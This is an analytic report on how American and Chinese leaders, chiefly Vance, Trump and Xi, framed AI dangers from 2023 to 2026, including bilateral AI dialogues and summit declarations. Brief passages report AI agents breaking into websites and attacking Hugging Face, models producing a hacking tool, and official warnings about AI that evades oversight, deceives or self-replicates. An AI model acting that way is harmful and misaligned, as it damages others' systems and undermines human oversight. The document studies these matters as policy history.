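The danger he took most seriously was hostile governments' use of AI. He said foreign adversaries had used it to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their military intelligence and spread propaganda. He promised to block such efforts, "full stop". He named no country, but then warned against cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, which Western officials usually associate with China. His answer was to protect American chips and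 build more American AI, so this danger supported his message about opportunity.

At the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools for liberty in the right ones, and compared AI to them. The comparison works well for misuse but leaves out loss of control, since a sword does nothing by itself. He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters".

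### Bank tellers, and a conversation in Rome

Vance answered his critics on 18 March at a conference in Washington run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said Americans should not fear productive new technologies and should "seek to dominate them", according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. One journalist had suggested that his Paris speech exposed a conflict between technology enthusiasts and populists, who worry about workers, but Vance saw no such conflict. According to Fox News, he recalled that people in the 1970s had expected cash machines to wipe out bank tellers' jobs, and said there was "too much fear that AI will simply replace jobs". But cash machines take over only part of a teller's work, so the example is less reassuring if AI can learn the rest.

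In May 2025 he had a longer and more searching conversation in Rome with Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist. Douthat brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which the United States and China race to build AI and its makers lose control of it within a few years. Vance said he had read it. He was again fairly relaxed about jobs, but he worried about how AI would change the way people treat one another, for example if lonely teenagers turned to chatbots for company. He said the American government was not equipped to provide the moral leadership that AI would require, but that the Catholic Church, which he joined as an adult, was equipped to do so.

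Douthat also asked whether the United States could pause if the technology became dangerous. Vance said he did not know. He feared that if America paused and China did not, Americans could end up subject to Chinese AI. He did not call the scenario absurd; his difficulty was with pausing. This was the closest he came in these two years to treating loss of control as a real possibility.

### The Pope's letter

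Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, about AI in May 2026. Vance told NBC News that what he had read of it sounded "very profound", according to Gizmodo's *With the Flames of Hell Licking at His Feet*. In the same interview, according to the Catholic news site Zeale, he compared the Pope with Leo XIII, who took office in the industrial age, and said that "if we make it through this successfully", the Church's moral leadership would be a large part of the reason. The "if" suggests that he did not consider a good outcome certain.

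Christopher Hale, a commentator on PBS, read the encyclical as a call for regulation and contrasted it with Vance's message in Paris. In the NBC remarks, Vance praised the Pope for asking the right questions about skills, war and human relationships, but did not endorse any regulation.

He took up one of the Pope's points that month at the Air Force Academy, where Biden had passed on the scientists' worry three years earlier. The Daily Signal's *Vance Echoes Pope Leo’s Message on AI in AF Commencement Address* (2026) quotes him as endorsing Leo's plea "not to outsource the most important moral decisions to digital technology". He applied it to the graduates, who might have to decide whom to kill. Human control here means that an officer must answer for a decision in war, a duty that falls on soldiers and not on the companies that supply them.

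In June Vance told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that he was frightened by how closely AI lets states and corporations watch people, but that he did not expect mass unemployment, RIA Novosti reports. In an interview summarised by the brokerage site Webull, he said the Industrial Revolution had created jobs as well as destroying them but had also produced severe inequality, and that sharing AI's gains would be the harder task. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) said it was unclear how such views might become policy. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the magazine that no country seemed to have a well-thought-out plan for AI's effects on work.

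Vance was blunter on a Christian podcast. Asked about the end times, he said there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around certain AI practices, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). Axios connects the remark to his unease about people treating AI as a person, which resembles the worry about chatbots he expressed in Rome.

### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

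In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies asked for regulation, and Trump called the danger a hoax. Vance told reporters on 14 September that every technology has risks but that he did not think "Americans should be scared of anything" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them, and thought it looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

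He explained his suspicion to the *New York Post* the same day, in an interview that Arvinte (2026) relays in Romanian in *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”*. Vance said the question was how the companies wanted the government to regulate them, and he objected to any arrangement that shielded them from competition law or let them behave like a cartel. He saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life. The steady erosion of privacy worried him much more than killer robots, and he complained that phones listen to family conversations to sell advertising. He also worried about inequality, arguing that the wealth gaps of the Industrial Revolution did much to bring fascism and communism to Europe.

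At the All-In Summit in Los Angeles that week, he asked why people at the frontier of AI were saying "we've built Frankenstein" and proposing a "one-world governance structure" in response. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told them, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. He said that if it was too late to stop, they should build defences. He complained that Anthropic's newest models had produced a hacking tool while companies "desperate" for protection against it could not get the defensive version.

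On 29 September, after a White House meeting with technology executives, Vance dismissed the danger of an AI takeover more firmly than he had two weeks earlier, when he said only that he saw no evidence of it. He said many Americans think of Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films that turns nuclear weapons and robots on humanity. "And that's just not gonna happen," he said, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He considered hacking the most obvious harm from advanced models so far. He wanted to try competition and existing product liability law first, and to add rules later if those failed. Careful regulation, he said, "can actually make us safer".

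### Whom would the rules protect?

Vance is describing regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it so that they serve its own interests. He had raised it in Paris, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, leaders should ask who would benefit.

There is a good argument for the suspicion. Much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for companies of any size. A large company can hire people to run tests and write reports, but a start-up may have to give up. In Paris, Vance said that some firms block European users to avoid the cost of the EU's privacy law. Regulators also know less about the most advanced models than the people who build them, so they might adopt the companies' own tests, which the companies already pass.

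Competition law strengthens the argument, because rival companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking the laws against cartels. They would also save money on research, and none would need to fear being overtaken. A slowdown that the government approved would give them these benefits legally. The plan Vance attacked was real, since Amodei had proposed that the industry coordinate to slow its progress.

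The argument does not depend on bad faith, because a person can sincerely ask for rules that protect his own company. Vance told the Los Angeles audience that people he knew considered Amodei "very earnest" and did not think his appeal was about regulatory capture.

The companies answer that lawmakers can write rules that apply only to the few firms with the most capable models, so that start-ups pay nothing, and that a company's interest in a rule is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. Sunil quotes Altman's warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Altman also warned against one person or company using a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else, which is close to Vance's fear of concentrated power.

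If one laboratory follows Vance's advice to stop and its competitors continue, the dangerous system still gets built, perhaps by somebody less careful. Vance had recognised this problem in Rome and doubted for the same reason that America could pause without China, but he did not let the companies use that argument. Altman gave Vance some support by criticising companies that would act responsibly only if others did, according to Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, which relays *The Guardian*.

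His demand for defensive tools is also harder to meet than it sounds. Software that finds a weakness for a bank to repair will also find it for a thief, so a company that releases the software widely may help both. This is a reason to choose recipients carefully, but not to leave hospitals or power companies without help.

Product liability works best after an ordinary accident, when a victim can sue a company that can pay. It would do little about a disaster too large for any company to compensate. Vance can rely on liability because he has ruled out an AI takeover. The risk of regulatory capture is therefore a strong reason to examine whom each proposed rule favours, but it does not show that AI needs no new rules.

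### The robot and the First Amendment

On 1 December 2026, four weeks after the Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections, Vance spoke to students at Samford University in Alabama. The Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty, which says the White House posted the video on its YouTube channel, reports that he warned robots would not take every job but could reduce Americans to something like wage slaves in their own country. He said superintelligence could bring great prosperity or extreme inequality, and Americans would decide which. In Paris he had promised that workers would "reap the rewards".

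He then told the students that while they worried about future jobs, "the robot" was already trying to take away their freedom of speech. According to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*, he cited the Book of Genesis, in which God gives dominion over the earth to man, "not a machine". He said super intelligence would be "just fine" as long as man was "in control of the robots, not the other way around". Biden had said almost the same thing about technology at the UN in 2023. But Vance went straight on to censorship on social media, so he was probably thinking about who decides what people may read and say.

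Vance asked Congress to pass protections for free speech in the age of super intelligence. The New Republic says this appeared to be his first favourable stance on free speech in the AI era, but he had already made freedom from censorship the third of his points in Paris. There he blamed foreign regimes and makers of image software that depicted George Washington as black, whereas at Samford he accused AI developers in general of pushing their politics on users. Molloy (2026), in *Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias, Liberal Bias*, objects that he seemed to exempt Elon Musk, who in her view is the only developer who has been caught doing it.

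### Where he differs from Trump

Digi24 presents Vance's willingness to consider that AI might be a real risk as a break with Trump's claim of a "hoax". The two differ little on an AI takeover, since by the end of September both were saying it would not happen. They differ more on the other dangers Vance raises, such as surveillance and inequality, about which Trump has said little. As president, Trump has not asked for new laws to restrain AI. He would also rely on a strong president, whereas Vance prefers courts and competition.

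Salon considers the difference cosmetic, because under either man's approach AI stays unregulated and the money keeps flowing. That is a fair description of September. Vance's request to Congress at Samford goes a little further, but it concerned speech and would not require anyone to test a model before releasing it. Salon also cites a *New York Times* report that advisers were urging Trump to be more careful about making blanket statements on AI's safety, so Vance may not have been the only one in the White House with concerns.

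### The four questions

| Danger | Paris, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | "Not gonna happen"; man must control the robots |
| Hacking | Regimes that infiltrate other countries' networks | The most obvious harm so far |
| Surveillance | By hostile governments | By governments and companies |
| Jobs and wages | AI will not replace people | Some jobs lost; inequality the greater danger |
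| Censorship | Foreign regimes, biased software | AI developers in general |

Vance usually describes the people at risk as Americans, especially workers, phone users and people who voice opinions. He speaks of human beings in general when he draws on his faith, as he did at Samford and when discussing the Pope's letter.

Vance's remedies are competition, liability, better cyber defence, chip controls and a law on free speech. He also looks to the Church for moral guidance, which no other leader in this record has done. He has told companies to stop building what they cannot control, but he has not proposed that the government force them to stop.

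These positions could help Vance if he runs for president in 2028. By blaming the companies, he can side with voters who distrust AI without asking for the slowdown that Trump opposes. He also has ties to both the Catholic Church and the billionaire investor Peter Thiel, on whom his early career depended. According to Gizmodo, Thiel told him to ignore the Pope's moral advice, including on AI. Vance praised the Pope's encyclical anyway, a month before his book about his faith came out.

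## What the two governments said together, and how each reported it

Vance told Ross Douthat in 2025 that he feared the consequences if America paused AI and China did not. Any limit on the technology may therefore depend on what the two governments can agree on. AI came up at six meetings between their presidents from November 2023 to November 2026, and each government wrote its own account afterwards. The accounts match most closely on the narrowest promise, made in Lima in 2024, that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understandings are broader, but the evidence for them is weaker.

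### Woodside and Lima

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between the two governments. The Chinese account also reported an agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI, but did not give the risks as the reason for it. It listed the dialogue with other agreed projects, including work against narcotics and renewed high-level contacts between the armed forces.

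American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and described them differently. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office, but they co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024.

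At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for care in developing military AI. The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint statement, but both included the sentence on nuclear weapons in almost the same words. Officials must have agreed on the wording, so neither government can easily claim that the other invented it.

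Under this sentence, an air force could still use AI to pick out missiles on a radar screen or to advise a president on how to respond, as long as a person decided whether to fire. The governments did not say how either could check that the other was keeping its word.

### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi met for the first time in Trump's second term on 30 October 2025, in Busan, South Korea. According to the Chinese account, Xi listed AI among the promising fields for cooperation, along with combating money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House fact sheet that followed was about trade.

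AI featured more prominently when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The following week, in answer to a reporter's question, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of developing and governing AI for the benefit of civilisation but did not name any danger.

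Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the two governments' accounts of that summit. She concluded that Washington was promoting deals while Beijing was promoting a doctrine, and that they meant different things by the "strategic stability" both claimed. In May, the White House based that stability on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, the American wording was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xi used the same three words in Washington, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. This suggests that the two governments can agree on wording within months when both care about a phrase.

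Commentators on both sides attributed the planned AI talks to their own country's strength. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. By contrast, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the discussions, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

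### Washington: one dialogue with two names

Before Xi's state visit of 23–25 September 2026, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports this alongside Xi's statement during the visit that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI for good and to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the talks, Xi also said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

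The two governments still agreed on a dialogue and on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House announced both late on Friday 25 September. Beijing did not comment at first, but Xinhua, the official news agency, published its version the next day in *Urgent* (2026).

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
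| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both countries agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

The two accounts agree on everything except the name. According to Reuters, Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the new term, which is polite but falls short of adopting it. Xinhua was still writing "AI" when the leaders met again in November. The White House's claim that the two governments agreed on a term is therefore true of American usage at most.

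The dialogue covers the same subject under either term, because Trump's executive order gives "Super Intelligence" the legal definition that "artificial intelligence" had before. But the difference shows how each side wanted to present the agreement. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his term, without Xi having to say so to Chinese readers.

### Did the dialogue meet?

Both governments said they were establishing a dialogue and, in the same announcement, gave a date for its "next" meeting, probably because a first meeting had just taken place. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York for trade talks, and the two teams also held "dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News calls this the first AI dialogue and says the two men chaired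 it.

The same newspaper reported in November that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round and were preparing it through their existing arrangements for trade talks. In a 24 November article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri discussed what the dialogue should take up next, and a caption still listed the round as due that month. These reports establish that the round was planned, but not that it took place or produced anything.

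The Korea Times took the American phrase "next exchange" to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. On that reading, the leaders kept the promise by talking about AI themselves, regardless of what their officials did eight days later. A government could use this looser reading to claim success.

Before the round, Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

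玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, gave a more detailed list in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"). Its writer, who had spoken to someone involved on the Chinese negotiating side, wanted the two countries to agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour by a model counts as serious loss of control. The writer also wanted rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. These are a commentator's suggestions, but they are far more specific about loss of control than anything Xi has said. They would also put on the agenda a danger that Trump had called a hoax.

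### A telephone line, and what to say on it

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. OpenAI had admitted that its software agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack by the United States. The two sides wanted the channel so that a prompt call could explain that it was an accident.

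Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks such a line would be a step in the right direction, but finds it unclear how either government in this example would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the caller would need to offer something more, such as the agents' logs or a promise to shut them down.

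The public statements also leave the basic rules open. Berkowitz points out that they do not specify which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they do not cover who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor AFP consulted, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, each of which would need a different contact on the other side.

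A government also cannot warn anyone about an accident it has not heard of. An opinion article in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao argues that leading AI companies in both countries do not yet supply the information the channel needs. No American federal law expressly requires them to report safety incidents to the government, though some states have passed such laws, and bills in Congress have stalled. Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September in which the companies promise to find and fix safety problems, but it does not oblige them to notify a regulator or set a deadline. This gap in reporting looks like the channel's most serious weakness, since better diplomacy cannot fix it.

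### Shenzhen: an agreement announced on television

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the APEC summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had reached an understanding that people must "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that the technology must never take major military actions on its own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip.

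According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Xinhua's account contains a different sentence. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the "safety risks" of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Rediff (2026) quotes Xinhua as using "security risks" instead, presumably because both phrases translate *anquan*.

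Bessent described an agreement between the two presidents that was limited to armed forces, whereas Xinhua quoted a call by Xi that covers AI in general and does not mention war. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's account also records a shared promise of more cooperation on AI and drug control, but that promise has no military content either.

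Xi did not mention AI's dangers in his Shenzhen speeches, but he did raise them privately with Trump, and Beijing made that public through Xinhua.

There are reasons to believe Bessent. He is the chief American negotiator with China, according to Bloomberg (*Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, in Mint), and he was at the talks. The White House's rapid-response account posted his words with a clip of the interview. Trump told reporters that day that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times). Such an agreement would also be a natural extension of the one in Lima.

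But Frudd also reports that the White House did not answer a request for more details before publication. Bessent was speaking to an American audience, and in the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that the United States had to stay ahead. He may have heard Xi's general sentence about human control and reported the part that mattered most to him. The safest conclusion is that an American official claims a military understanding and that China has published a broader, compatible sentence.

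The two governments could have put the understanding in writing, since Trump and Xi issued a joint declaration with Vladimir Putin the same day. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". All three governments published similar versions, which differed mainly in the order of the leaders' names, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*. The other points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts. None of the points is about AI, so the declaration did not commit Russia to the promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima.

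The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Even so, a reader can quote its exact words against any of the three signatories. Chinese officials can't be held to Bessent's understanding in the same way, because it has no such text.

### Trump's reports of what Xi thinks

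On 14 September, in the post where he called AI's threat to humanity a hoax, Trump wrote that Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. But according to his published remarks, Xi had asked governments in a Shanghai speech two months earlier to guard against losing control of AI. Ten days after Trump's post, he asked in Washington for AI to remain under human control.

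Trump's claim has some basis. Xi has not asked for a pause and tells his officials to develop AI faster, so it is fair to say that China will not slow down. But saying that China will do nothing would be inaccurate, because Chinese regulators already restrict what chatbots may tell the public and Xi has asked them for more rules.

Trump made a similar claim shortly before the September summit, when he posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence where it was and added, "That is China's position also." After the Shenzhen meeting, he told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd reports that Trump would accept "reasonable" rules, but not ones that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

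In ten weeks Trump gave three descriptions of Xi's view. He said Xi opposed obstructing AI when Trump was attacking calls for regulation, was satisfied with the status quo when Trump was too, and favoured moderate rules once Trump was open to them. Xi's own words hardly changed in that time. Trump may sincerely have taken Xi's courtesy for agreement, and his last description is much closer to Xi's record than his first. But his accounts are better evidence of what he wanted at the time than of what Xi thinks.

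The same caution applies whenever one side reports what the other side's leader said. In its account of Shenzhen, Xinhua reported Trump as saying that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", which Beijing very much wanted him to say. Readers should check for that statement in an American text or a recording before relying on it, and should look to Xi's own words for his views on AI.

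### Three meanings of "human control"

The phrase "human control" has had three different scopes in these texts, and the two governments have jointly put less in writing about each wider one.

| What humans are to control | Source | What a government would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts of Lima, 2024 | Keep a person in charge of the order to launch |
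| Major military actions | Bessent on CNBC, 2026 | Define "major", and involve a person in each such action |
| AI as a whole | Xi in Washington and Shenzhen, 2026 | Ensure that people can stop or correct any system, including those of private companies |

The nuclear promise is the easiest of the three to keep, because few leaders want a machine to decide on a nuclear war, and a launch order is a single, rare decision that a government can assign to a person. The difficult cases arise earlier, when software indicates that an attack is under way and that person has a few minutes to respond. The Lima sentence does not cover the quality of the software's advice.

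Bessent's version would require more, but how much more depends on which of his phrases applies. If a person must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, navies would have to give up or redesign the guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. If the rule covers only "major" actions, those guns could stay, and perhaps so could a drone that chooses its own target in a skirmish. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", since an officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds is involved but not necessarily in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI because it would let them act faster than an enemy.

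Xi's version is the broadest and the hardest to keep. It covers software agents at private companies as well as missiles, and the July attack on Hugging Face by such agents would already have violated it. To honour it, a government would have to decide what companies must prove about a system before releasing it, and perhaps keep some systems off the market. Xi has not explicitly accepted such limits for China, and Trump opposes controls on the technology.

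Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, however, Bessent spoke of keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", a phrase about AI in general and almost as broad as Xi's. So Trump's negotiator was willing to use this language in public, as long as it did not specify which systems a government would have to stop.

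## How the language changed, and why

American leaders changed their language about AI's dangers abruptly in early 2025 and partly reversed the change in 2026. When Bessent said in November 2026 that human judgment should stay in command of AI, he sounded more like Biden in 2023 than like Vance in Paris. Chinese leaders changed their language more slowly, adding new dangers to a message about development that stayed much the same.

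### Six speakers, four years

The table covers the same four questions for each speaker, in each year when the speaker said enough to answer them. The last column is inferred, since politicians rarely say what they stand to gain. Xi's 2024 entry comes from the Third Plenum decision.

| Speaker and year | Which danger? | To whom? | What remedy? | What did the speaker stand to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
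| Biden and Harris, 2023 | Fraud, hacking, bioweapons, biased software | Individuals, democracy, humanity | Test results from companies, laws, shared norms | Other countries copy American rules |
| Biden, 2024 | Deepfakes, bioweapons, dictators' use of AI | Voters, people everywhere | Ban on voice impersonation, global norms | Protection from fakes in an election year |
| Biden, January 2025 | Harm to rights and jobs, losing to China | Americans, humanity | Safeguards and an American lead | His policy outlasts him |
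| Trump, 2024 | Deepfakes, losing to China | Himself, the world | A quick solution he did not specify | Donations from the industry |
| Trump, 2025 | Too little electricity, an unnamed danger | America | Power plants, fewer rules | Investment and growth |
| Trump, 2026 | Losing the lead, "bad elements" | America | The president, police and prosecutors | Growth, power over the companies |
| Vance, 2025 | Overregulation, hostile regimes | American industry and workers | Light rules, chip controls | Sales of American AI abroad |
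| Vance, 2026 | Hacking, surveillance, inequality, censorship | Workers, phone users, people who voice opinions | Competition, liability, a free speech law | Support from voters who distrust AI |
| Xi, 2023 | Unnamed risks, foreign sanctions | Humanity, poorer countries | Human control, systems people can audit | Relief from chip limits |
| Xi, 2024 | Unnamed risks to public safety and opinion | The Chinese public | *Anquan* oversight | Party control of information |
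| Xi, 2025 | Falling behind, "unprecedented" risks | China, poorer countries | Laws, monitoring, emergency response, WAICO | Chip independence, a say over world rules |
| Ding, 2025 | Disorderly competition | All countries | Strong rules under the UN | Limits that also bind Washington |
| Xi, 2026 | Falling behind, abuse, loss of control | Humanity, poorer countries | The 2025 safeguards, for every government | Influence through WAICO |

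American leaders' language changed most in January 2025, when the administration changed. In 2023 Biden and Harris described how scammers or faulty software could hurt patients, tenants and teenagers. In 2025 Trump and Vance hardly mentioned such people and complained instead about regulators and a shortage of electricity. The fear that AI could escape human control had never been prominent in American leaders' statements, and Biden had mentioned it only as a worry of some scientists.

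Trump and Biden both talked about beating China before Trump returned to office, Trump in June 2024 and Biden in his farewell address. Trump's speeches departed further from Biden's approach than his written policy did. Presenting his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he attacked Biden's "crazy rules", but Whitford (2025), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, found some continuity in the plan itself, particularly on studying and testing advanced models. *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), from Stanford HAI, a university research institute, emphasized the break more, since the plan's main theme is winning a race by removing regulatory barriers. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can test models to reassure customers as well as to find out whether they are dangerous.

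In 2026 Trump and Vance became more specific about some dangers of AI, but both denied that machines would take over. Vance added hacking, surveillance by companies and inequality to the dangers he named, and Trump conceded that AI had "some bad elements". In 2024 Trump had left open the possibility of a takeover, and in 2025 Vance had discussed it seriously with Douthat.

Xi's language did not change as sharply. He called for both development and human control in 2023, and still did in 2026. In between, he called for an emergency response system, then began to mention risks that arise within the technology and the possibility of losing control of it. He also offered more to poorer countries. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group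 of emerging economies.

### Four summit declarations

Leaders adjust their words to each audience, so it helps to compare texts that governments wrote for similar occasions, such as the four declarations from the international AI summits. The host and the other delegations influence a declaration's wording, but each government decides for itself whether to sign.

| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Loss of control | United States | China |
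|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Unintended issues of control" | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe risks", including help with chemical and biological weapons | AI that evades oversight or copies itself | Joined | Stayed out |
| Paris, February 2025 | Absent | Absent | Refused | Joined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Absent | Absent | Joined | Joined |

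In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models might do catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and traced part of the risk to problems of "alignment with human intent". When Xi himself spoke of loss of control in 2026, his words were new for a Chinese leader of his rank, but his government had accepted the idea through a vice-minister almost three years earlier.

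The Seoul summit produced two main texts, both of which are in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general text. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU gave the most precise description of loss of control in the summit series. They warned of models that might get round their safeguards, deceive people, or replicate and adapt themselves without permission.

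The United States joined both Seoul texts and China joined neither, though China did not rule out taking part in future, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. China's reasons are unclear. The leaders promised to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase missing from the Bletchley text, and that alone might have kept China from joining them. But China also stayed out of the ministers' statement, which does not contain the phrase. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, did join the voluntary safety commitments that developers made in Seoul.

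In Paris the signatories called for AI that was "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", according to DW (2025), so safety was one of seven qualities. China Daily (2025) reports that 58 countries signed, including China. The United States and Britain refused. According to CEPA, a Washington research centre, they feared that the statement would slow innovation and complained that it did too little on security. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that Washington found the text too alarming, since it contained less about danger than either of the texts the United States had signed before. The refusal also gave Beijing an opportunity, and China Daily quoted analysts who thought the American absence made Xi's 2023 governance initiative more relevant.

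India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including China and the United States, and two international organisations as endorsing the New Delhi declaration. CEPA points out that the declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety". The Bletchley text contains "risk" 18 times, counting "risk-based". The New Delhi text mentions only "potential security aspects" and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Choosing "security" over "safety" would have made little difference to the Chinese delegation, because *anquan* translates both. But signing did not commit either government to guard against catastrophe.

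The change of American president cannot explain all of this softening. The later summits included many more governments, which have their own priorities. Before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), reports that governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A larger summit would probably have talked more about access to AI whoever was president. Yet the G7, a small group of rich democracies, also moved away from risk. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that the G7's leaders expressed concern in 2025 about power grids and about people being left out of the AI boom, but did not mention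 deepfake fraud or AI-powered biological threats.

By mid-2026 the two governments were also collecting signatures for their own projects. Tanner and colleagues report that 34 countries joined the United States in a June statement favouring a pro-growth approach, and that 29 signed an agreement in July to found WAICO.

### Measuring the company words keep

Counting uses of "risk" does not show what officials mean by the word. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked at which words officials use near "safety" and *anquan*. They collected official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including Biden's executive order and Xi's governance initiative, and recorded which terms appeared together within a moving 15-word window.

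The measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, compares how often two terms appear in the same window with how often they would by chance. If *p(x)* and *p(y)* are the shares of windows that contain each term and *p(x,y)* is the share that contain both, the score is ln[*p(x,y)* / (*p(x)p(y)*)] divided by −ln *p(x,y)*. Suppose "safety" appears in 10% of windows, "robustness" in 5%, and both in 2%. By chance, both would appear in only 0.5% of windows, so they appear together four times as often as expected, and the score is about 0.35. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

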